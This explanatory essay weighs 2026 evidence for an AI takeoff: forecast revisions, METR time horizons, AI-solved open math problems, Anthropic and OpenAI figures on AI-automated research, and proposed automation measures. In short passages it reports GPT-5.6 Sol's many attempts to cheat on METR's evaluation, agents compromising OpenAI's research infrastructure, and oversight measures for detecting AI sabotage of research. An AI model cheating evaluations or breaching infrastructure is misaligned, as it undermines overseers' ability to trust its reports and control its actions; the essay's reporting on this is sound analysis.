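In August the team began to rely most on another measure, how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Kokotajlo, its most aggressive forecaster, then gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

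METR's study of Anthropic was the main reason. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the extra 0.9 in speed, which gives an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The team therefore had good reason to distrust the model, and says it can't yet explain what went wrong.

Lifland and colleagues support the new dates with several simpler extrapolations, most of which point to some time between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because several use data from the same company, including employees' estimates of how much AI helps them. If the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, all of these dates would be too early. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collects other forecasters' reactions to the same study, some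 of them sceptical. These revisions aren't further evidence for someone who has already taken METR's finding into account.

The team also grades its old predictions, which few forecasters do. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how fast each measurable quantity changed with the pace the scenario predicted. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of that pace, so a change predicted to take 13 months took 20. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By August 2026 the team put the pace at 70 to 90%, depending on which measures it used and how it combined them. The team's largest error was expecting AI to become far more prominent in opinion polls. The scenario also has China merging its AI projects in mid-2026, but there was no sign of that.

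In November Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's speed-up of research was five months *ahead* of the scenario. This result concerns one quantity at one company, and that quantity is harder to measure than most of the others, so it doesn't mean the earlier grades were wrong. But the rest of the scenario depends on that quantity.

Progress at 65 to 90% of the predicted pace is a good result for a scenario that many readers thought absurd in 2025. It shows that the team understood the first two years fairly well. It is much weaker evidence about the jump from coder to superintelligence, where no prediction has yet come due. The predicted date for the coder, March 2027, is now close, but outsiders cannot easily observe whether a company would rather lose its engineers or its AI.

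### Which trends would be signs

A steady doubling every four months is weak evidence that a takeoff is near. We would probably see it before a takeoff, but it could also happen if developers just kept getting better at training AI on problems with checkable answers. The drop in doubling time from seven months to four is somewhat stronger evidence. But it coincided with a new training method, and *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once that method used a large share of companies' computing power. The doubling time was 3.6 months in November, so growth hadn't slowed yet. If this record is between one and a half times and twice as likely when a takeoff is near as when it isn't, it raises a 10% probability to between 14 and 18%. Those ratios are guesses, but it is hard to justify much larger ones while models do so much worse on messy work.

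Doubling times that kept shrinking would be a much better sign. The latest change, from about 4 months to 3.6, is too small to count, because ErnestScribbler's different analyses of the same data moved the doubling time by nearly as much. A real change would also take a while to detect. Starting from 40 hours, task length would reach 320 hours after one year if the doubling time stayed at four months, and about 420 if it shrank by 10% with each doubling. That difference is well within METR's error bars. After two years the figures would be about 2,600 and 17,000 hours, which are far enough apart to distinguish, but both are longer than a work year and nobody could measure them properly.

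The most informative trend is probably the horizon on real research inside AI companies, which is still short enough to measure. If it began doubling every two months and kept doing so across several new models, without a matching jump in compute spending, that would be strong evidence of a takeoff, especially if models also began to design tests that METR's staff wanted to use. A return to seven-month doublings despite rising spending would count against a takeoff in the next few years. So would benchmark horizons of years alongside in-house horizons that stayed at a few hours, since AI would be getting better at the tests without getting much better at research.

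## The mathematical problems AI solved in 2026

Solving an open problem in mathematics is closer to real research than completing METR's programming tasks, because nobody knows the answer beforehand. In the second half of 2026, AI systems solved open problems faster than mathematicians ever had. If a takeoff would start with a burst of capability in some field, this run of solutions is the best candidate so far.

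### How large the burst was

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong user djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months to early December, AI systems, or people using them heavily, produced many results, and 32 of the top 100 problems were solved, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most solved in any earlier year was four. The recent annual rate was 16 times that record and more than 60 times the average.

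Counting mentions favours famous problems, which aren't always the hardest. But it does keep out obscure problems that nobody had seriously tried to solve.

djbinder found no sign that AI depended on finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The burst would be less impressive if most of the results were counterexamples, because a single counterexample refutes a general claim, and a computer can sometimes find one by trying an enormous number of cases.

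The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company claimed full solutions to 63% and special cases of another 27%. Here too, about a fifth were counterexamples. OpenAI included complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, for 42% of the results. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which is normal for mathematics at this level.

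OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so its success rate was about 9%. The average result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. AI companies don't always report how many attempts failed. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results at under $2,000 each, Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

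The number of solved problems probably exaggerates how suddenly AI improved. Mathematicians had been adding to the list for more than a century, so the first systems good enough to solve many of these problems had a large backlog. Even if AI's ability had risen steadily, problems of similar difficulty would have been solved at about the same time. At the recent pace, the other 68 would be solved in about 13 months. The count would then stop however capable AI became, so it can't show whether progress is still speeding up.

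### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of its seven Millennium Prize problems, one of which is to determine whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. Infinite speed would be a singularity in the mathematical sense, and the equations would no longer describe real fluids, which can't move infinitely fast. In September OpenAI published a proof that the speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

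OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company's staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set a new, unreleased model to work on all the open ones. For the Navier–Stokes problem, they asked some groups of AI agents to prove that the fluid stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.

They also tried some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one in about 50 hours by showing that a fluid without viscosity can blow up with no outside force. The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the new solution. Later they switched to a version of the model with more training. They also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

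A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. It constructs a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. The hard part is making huge terms in the equations cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

The 88 hours understate the effort. If all 10,000 agents had run the whole time, they would have worked 880,000 hours in total, or about 440 working years for one person. People chose the problem and decided when to change course, while the agents found the mathematical argument.

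The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) says they were building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, and that the proofs differ significantly. But it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If that happened, the agents' result was less independent than it looks. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, in which the fluid blows up with no outside force.

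### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns certain points where the zeta function equals zero. The positions of these zeros determine how closely the number of primes below any given size follows a simple formula. Mathematicians know that these zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that they all lie on the strip's centre line.

In August Claude improved a decades-old bound on how many of the zeros are on the line. In October OpenAI's release included a proof that there are no zeros in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. The mathematician Tim Santens said in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction". On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis.

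MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account of how he steered the work. He started in a simpler setting, then moved to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end. So a person seems to have shaped the mathematics more directly here than in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project.

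The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. There is no version that people can follow, so mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet know why. Romero reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

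A person may have reached the same result without AI. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that hours after Alpöge's announcement, a Stanford mathematician announced a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, which others are still checking. If the proof is correct, the problem was not as far beyond human ability as its reputation suggested.

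### Whether the results were new

These proofs are hard to reconcile with Erden's view that systems trained on existing data can't expand knowledge. Some evidence supports the weaker claim that AI only recombines ideas people already had. Roman Sauer, another mathematician who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, found one of his own favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. OpenAI's October paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

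Mathematicians also make discoveries by combining known ideas. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, said in March that proving the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. By that standard, a new combination can be a breakthrough.

Some of the ideas also seem to be new in a stronger sense. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She thought the paper was horribly written but said it introduces a "completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones researchers had been using.

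### Cheap and exact checking

Until recently, writing a proof that a computer could check was extremely tedious. Cook (2026) notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that OpenAI published a computer-checkable proof at the same time as the ordinary one. With an automatic check, a company can train a model on attempts known to be right. It can also run thousands of attempts and keep the few that succeed. OpenAI's system failed on nine out of ten problems in October, but failures a computer can detect waste little more than computing time. In a field without such a check, experts would have to read every one of 4,000 attempts to find the good ones, and many of the bad ones would be persuasive.

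Checking isn't perfect even in mathematics. More than half of the October results had no complete Lean proof. Lean also confirms only that a proof establishes the statement somebody typed in. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts still have to make sure it is the right statement. This is fairly easy for the October result on the zeta function, whose Lean statement is nine lines long.

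Most research has no comparable way to check a result. A new drug needs years of trials, and historians can disagree about a document indefinitely. AI research is somewhere in between, since a training run produces a score, but a good score can be expensive to get and may not mean that the system is useful. Patel still expects AI development to follow the same course as mathematics. One reason to doubt this is that models designed tests for METR's staff, and the staff found none of them useful. Williams says AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

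Correct proofs may also be slow to affect anything else. Three days after the October release, Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of the results, though he expected some once people understood the ideas. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines a future in which AI is superhuman at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls. He does not predict this, but the 17 million lines that nobody can read make it easier to imagine.

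### Whether forecasters expected it

In July 2025, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) says few mathematicians had expected AI to get that good so quickly.

Forecasts for famous open problems were much less accurate. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that AI would solve one within 27 years, and AI did so in three. If the chance were the same each year, their forecast would imply about a 7% probability of success in the first three years. The experts on the LEAP panel were closer, giving a 60% chance by 2040.

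Forecasters were still too cautious in the last few months before the Riemann proof. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and prediction markets also gave Riemann low odds. One miss at 10% is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but all these forecasts underestimated the pace of progress.

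Forecasts that extended the recent trend were more accurate. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) wrote on 13 September that it was hard to imagine such rapid progress continuing for another year, but that he expected it to. OpenAI's October release and the Riemann proof both followed within ten weeks.

Shortly before the breakthrough, most experts saw no way to achieve it, as with nuclear energy. But the parallel with AGI is only partial, because a proof is a much better-defined goal than general intelligence.

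### How strong a sign it is

Yudkowsky, as quoted by Williams, called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He compared its proof to a private company's announcement that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Bombs usually need about 90%, so he seems to have meant that the danger is close but not yet here.

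A sign that people name in advance deserves more weight than one they pick afterwards, but the best-known earlier example isn't quite such a sign. In a 2014 book, Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into a computer to prove the Riemann hypothesis. His example illustrates what an AI might do with a badly chosen goal, and doesn't imply that any AI able to find a proof must be dangerous.

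A burst of mathematical results would probably come before a takeoff, because AI that can take over AI research should be able to solve many well-defined problems first. But a burst could easily happen without a takeoff, since developers train their models heavily on problems with checkable answers. Suppose, as guesses, that there is a 10% probability that a takeoff is near, and that a burst has a 90% chance of appearing if it is and a 50% chance if it isn't. Seeing the burst would then raise the probability to about 17%. Anyone who has already revised their estimate because of METR's time horizons should revise it less for the mathematical results, since similar training probably explains much of both.

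### Claims that the singularity has begun

Some prominent people think the singularity has already arrived or is very close. Gary Marcus replied to several of them in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, before the autumn's proofs came out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made the claim on a podcast, and Elon Musk had been making it for years. As far as Marcus knows, none of the executives has defined "singularity". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke only of "foothills", which Marcus considers safer.

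Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, defines the singularity as a loop in which AI produces new knowledge and people or machines use some of it to build better AI. One of his examples is a proof from OpenAI's October release about multiplying matrices, the basic operation in neural networks. It shows that for very large *n*, the work needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices grows no faster than about *n*<sup>2.25</sup>, where the previous record was about *n*<sup>2.37</sup>. Even for matrices with 10,000 rows, that difference is only a factor of three, and extra overhead in the new method could easily cancel it. So there is no sign yet that this proof makes AI better.

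Other parts of the loop exist, but they also existed before 2026. They are recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, so Bauschard's definition would count many developments that never lead to a takeoff.

Marcus goes through several other definitions. He argues that people can still switch AI off, that they haven't merged with it as Kurzweil predicted, and that there is no age of abundance. He also points to companies that are quietly rehiring workers. Rehiring and the lack of abundance are weak evidence against a singularity that has only just begun, because economic effects would probably come late. His strongest argument uses Good's standard of surpassing people at every intellectual activity. Marcus listed ten things that AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and by his count AI could do at most two of them. The autumn's proofs don't change that conclusion, because a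 system can be superhuman at mathematics and still be worse than people at much else.

He is less convincing on the idea that a singularity is a point beyond which nobody can see the future, saying only that he doesn't think we are there yet. On 22 September the mathematician Antonio Auffinger (2026) wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics* that none of his colleagues could predict where they would be in two years, or even three months. Two weeks later OpenAI released its 372 results. Prediction has clearly become harder in mathematics, but Vinge meant a failure of prediction across all human affairs. Outside mathematics some forecasts still hold up well, including the extrapolation of METR's faster trend.

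Altman and Musk's claim also fails if "singularity" means that some quantity becomes infinite, because no measure of AI has. If it means an intelligence explosion, solved math problems can't show whether the claim is true, because an explosion depends on how much of the work of building better AI current systems can do.

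## What AI companies report about AI doing their research

Only the companies that build the leading models can see how much of their research their AI systems do, and in 2026 two of them published detailed figures. The main example is *When AI builds itself*, a June essay by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, published by Anthropic. It uses "recursive self-improvement" more narrowly than Ord does, to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic says no system can do this yet.

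### Anthropic's figures

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

The number of lines of code each engineer merges per day has also grown. It was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 was about eight times the 2024 level. The essay's introduction gives the same multiple for code per quarter, compared with 2021 to 2025.

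If engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to and Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times everything an engineer used to merge. Engineers who mostly direct Claude probably aren't typing more than they did in 2024. It's more likely that Claude's true share is higher or that other tools generate much of the rest. Anthropic says that its method misses some of Claude's lines and that not all the other lines are handwritten.

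A third figure comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster version must pass the same tests of correctness as the original. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

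The 52-fold speed-up refers to how fast the finished code runs, not how fast Claude works. It depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Both models took the same test, so the rise from 3 to 52 is still good evidence of improvement at this kind of task.

### Why more code isn't the same as faster research

Counting lines treats longer programs as more output, and AI can easily write more code than a job needs. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also mentions that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about a billion saved changes in 2025. The site was on pace for 14 billion in 2026, though programmers are surely not producing fourteen times as much useful software.

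Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But if Anthropic would never have given an engineer four years for this, the fixes were probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

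Even useful code speeds up only part of research. Suppose a project takes 100 days. AI makes 60 days of the work ten times faster but doesn't help with the other 40, which people spend waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. The project now takes 6 + 40 = 46 days, so it goes about 2.2 times faster overall. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole project if AI does that share ten times faster | Whole project if AI does it instantly |
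|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 times faster | 2.5 times faster |
| 80% | 3.6 times faster | 5 times faster |
| 90% | 5.3 times faster | 10 times faster |
| 99% | 9.2 times faster | 100 times faster |

In the 46-day project, doubling the AI's speed would save only three more days, while extending its help from 60% of the work to 80% would save 18. A company's research speed could therefore level off even as its AI gets faster at writing code, unless AI also takes over other parts of the job.

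At Anthropic, engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, so human review has become a bottleneck. Claude also reviews every change, and Anthropic calculates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Staff also have far more ideas than the company can pursue.

The fourfold speed-up that Cunningham and colleagues used in their calculation comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff. It is the median answer when staff compared their output with Mythos Preview to what they would have produced without any AI. METR's measurement of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic uses a different baseline, but a gap of this size is unsurprising, because if AI made 60% of the work four times faster, the work as a whole would go 1.8 times faster.

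### Trials with programmers

People can also be wrong about how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly every task, METR decided at random, with even odds, whether they could use AI.

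Tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

So these programmers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their reported fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold. Nobody knows whether they did, but Anthropic cites the trial as one reason to think the true gain in March was somewhat lower than the poll result.

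The 19% figure doesn't describe AI in late 2026. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and fewer than half had used the main editing tool before. Their projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. The programmers also knew the code unusually well, which left less for AI to add. Becker and colleagues say the result doesn't show that AI is useless in other settings.

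METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9%.

METR considers these results unreliable because the people and tasks that AI helps most were missing. Many programmers didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it.

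Keeping tasks out of the trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has two ten-hour tasks, and AI cuts one to an hour but doesn't help with the other. AI reduces the total from 20 hours to 11. If the programmer keeps the first task out of the trial, METR will find no effect.

Timing the work also became harder, because people did other things while their agents ran. METR concluded that AI probably helped more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much more. The programmers' reluctance to work without AI isn't strong evidence either, since those in the first trial also thought AI was helping them.

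METR has proposed running shorter trials with higher pay, or giving all participants the same fixed tasks. These changes might solve the recruitment problem, but a trial with open-source programmers still wouldn't measure how fast an AI company does research, because training a leading model involves long experiments and expensive computing that these programmers don't deal with.

### What Claude still lacks

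Anthropic says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. It remains much worse at choosing goals, including deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Researchers often call this skill "research taste".

In one experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored results from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. As in mathematics, the agents had a reliable way to check their progress. Their method didn't transfer cleanly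 to full-scale models.

Anthropic tested judgement more directly, using 129 past moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to each point and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

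Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so Claude only had to beat a known mistake. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview would beat the researcher about 42% of the time. The improvement over five months is better evidence than the 64% figure, though it comes from one small set of cases judged by a Claude model.

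Anthropic describes three possible futures:

1. The trend stalls, because taste can't be gained by scaling up current methods or because chips and energy run short.
2. AI does most of the development work while people still set directions and judge results. Companies of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or more.
3. AI systems design and build their own successors, at a pace that depends mainly on computing power, and people mostly oversee and check the work.

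The company thinks it is probably heading for the second future. It considers the first unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving, so far without slowing. This is weak evidence, since progress that follows an S-curve doesn't slow until late.

Anthropic also argues that gains would compound even if Claude never developed good research taste, because big new ideas in AI come years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This description of progress seems largely right. But if people had to keep doing a fixed 5% of the work, research could never go more than 20 times faster, however good AI became at the rest. Even so, a twentyfold speed-up might well be enough for a singularity in Vinge's sense.

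### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that its models wrote or co-wrote a share of its code similar to Anthropic's, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. OpenAI has also reported how its models do on research tasks, usually in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it announced that the largest version, Sol, had post-trained a smaller one, Luna, which means training it in particular skills and behaviour after its initial training. A researcher gave Sol a short, loosely worded prompt, and Sol found the settings, chose the chips and started the run. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* includes a correction from Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, who said Sol had adapted most of the settings from its own post-training. Liu still called this a huge deal because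 it saved two senior researchers perhaps two weeks.

The GPT-5.6 system card makes more cautious claims than OpenAI did at launch. When OpenAI gave its models five hours and one chip to improve a small model, they often relied on a narrow set of strategies. They could not yet reliably design and carry out a full post-training plan for different models and goals.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it was the company's first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 78% on 41 real problems from the company's own experiments, equivalent to solving 32 of them. The problems had taken experienced researchers hours to days to solve. OpenAI still rated Astra below the "High" level for self-improvement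 in its safety framework.

OpenAI also tests how much AI can speed up the training of a small language model. The best human solution cuts the time by 72%, which makes training about 3.6 times faster. A 52-fold speed-up would mean a 98% cut, so this test seems to leave much less room for improvement than Anthropic's, and comparing the two companies' scores would be a mistake. Astra did better than Sol, but OpenAI says that success at this scale doesn't show that an AI can run the training of a leading model.

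OpenAI's most quoted figure measures how much its staff use agents. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as "more than three days of research output" for each human day. But the figure measures how long agents run, not what they achieve. Four agents that each spend two hours on the same bug count as one full agent-workday, even if three of them fail.

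Other figures from OpenAI give a better idea of what the agents do:

- The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.
- Researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since records began in January 2025, though the company also had much more computing power.
- Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.
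- High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because the work that AI can't do will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

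Automation can also cause delays. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. Counts of agent hours or lines of code leave out such delays, but an estimate of overall research speed would have to include them.

### Clark's forecast

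Clark thinks there is a better than 60% chance that an AI system will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. That date is nine months after OpenAI's target for an automated researcher. The two dates only weakly support each other, because people at both companies see similar systems and trends.

The Luna case shows that it may be hard to agree on whether the forecast has come true. Sol ran much of Luna's post-training, but Luna was smaller than Sol and not its successor, and people had already worked out most of the settings. In 2028 an AI might do everything except choose the budget and approve the release, and people would disagree about whether that counts as fully training a successor.

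The forecast is also about how independently AI can work, not how fast. An AI could train its successor without help and still take as long as people do, if most of the time is spent on experiments and the final training run. Someone could agree with Clark and still doubt that the loop would be strong enough to sustain itself. But an AI that trained its successor without help would be much better evidence of a coming takeoff than any share of AI-written code, because it would remove the part of the work that now limits the speed-up. If AI still needed people to choose its experiments in 2029, that would count against a takeoff in the next few years, though only slightly against one by 2050.

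### What outsiders can check

AI companies benefit when investors, customers and potential recruits believe that their research is speeding up. OpenAI repeats the 3.1 figure in *The work now within reach*, an essay that connects agents' research to the products OpenAI's customers depend on. In safety documents, companies can have the opposite incentive, because a high rating for self-improvement may require them to adopt costly safeguards.

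Both companies seem open about the weaknesses of their figures. Anthropic published the 20% result as well as the 64%, and OpenAI reported how often people had to step in. The bigger problem is that the companies choose what to measure. Both say AI is speeding up their research, but in these accounts neither gives a figure for the research as a whole.

Outside tests have limits too. In June, METR (2026) examined GPT-5.6 Sol and found so many attempts to cheat that it didn't trust its own measurement of the model's time horizon. Excluding those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but it relied partly on test scores that OpenAI supplied.

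These abilities may also become harder to test on public models. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Willison quotes, Anthropic says it has limited how well Claude helps build leading language models. An outsider who tested Claude on this work could therefore find it less capable than Anthropic's own staff do.

For these reasons, the company figures should only modestly raise a person's estimate of the probability that a takeoff is near. One would expect roughly these figures shortly before a takeoff, but also if coding tools had become very good and nothing more followed. If such reports are 1.5 times as likely when a takeoff is near, they raise a 10% probability to about 14%. The increase should be smaller for anyone who has already counted METR's findings or the calculations of loop strength, since those partly depend on the same companies' data.

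Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to publish more about how AI tools speed up its work, and that OpenAI thinks companies should have to track their progress publicly. Anthropic currently counts merged lines of code and OpenAI counts agent hours, and nobody can convert one measure into the other.

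## Proposed measures of how far AI research is automated

In March 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues) proposed 14 measures to track how much of AI research and development (R&D) is automated, whether this speeds up progress, and whether people can still oversee the work. Most of the team works at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. Outsiders could compare AI companies if all of them reported the same measures.

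| What the measures track | Measures |
|---|---|
| Performance on research tasks | AI's scores on tests of AI research; AI alone compared with people and with mixed teams; the fall in compute needed for a given score |
| Staff | Researchers' estimates of how much AI helps them; how they spend their time; their number and the spread in their performance |
| Compute | Its division among training, experiments, AI agents used inside the company, and customers |
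| Spending | The share of research spending that goes to compute |
| Oversight | Whether monitoring catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; AI's part in major decisions; defects in AI-made work; real attempts by AI to subvert research; lists of what AI may do without approval |

Test scores should change first, because an AI has to be able to do a task before anyone delegates it to the AI. Chan and colleagues concede that many of the other measures lag, since they record automation that has already happened.

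### Five of the measures in detail

Of the proposed measures, compute efficiency comes closest to measuring software progress directly. If developers need half as much compute this year to reach last year's score, efficiency has doubled. Chan and colleagues would expect large, sustained gains if AI were producing improvements faster. In a takeoff, the doublings would also come faster and faster. They would be the most convincing evidence of a takeoff if the companies' stock of chips hardly grew over the same period.

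This measure can mislead because some improvements help mainly in large models. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older type at one training size and 26 times as efficient at a size 30 times larger. A company that moved from the smaller size to the larger would record a fourfold gain without anyone having a new idea.

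A company could measure how its researchers spend their time by running software that sorts their on-screen activity into categories. A shift from writing code and designing experiments to directing AI and checking its output would be strong evidence of automation. Close to a takeoff, the time spent checking might fall too, as people left whole projects to AI. But it could also fall because staff had become careless, or rise because AI's work had got worse. The software would also miss work done away from a screen.

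Headcount is easier to collect, and outsiders can estimate it from sites such as LinkedIn, but it may rise even as automation advances. While some tasks still require people, each person becomes more valuable, so companies may keep hiring until shortly before they need hardly anyone.

As AI takes over research, a larger share of a company's compute should go to agents that work for its own staff. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing this use with the compute that serves customers, because a company that simply doubles in size should double both, leaving the ratio unchanged. But the ratio can also change when research is no more automated than before. If a company makes its internal agents four times as efficient, they can do the same work on a quarter of the compute, which would lower the ratio. The ratio also rises if customers leave.

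Capital's share of research spending is the fraction that goes to compute. It should rise if AI replaces researchers, because money would move from salaries to chips, but it also rises when companies buy chips for bigger training runs. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on research staff and $2 billion on compute, which makes the share 67%. If it doubles its compute to train a larger model, the share rises to 80%, even though AI has not taken over any researcher's work. Data on how the company divides its compute would show the difference, because the extra chips would be training models rather than running agents.

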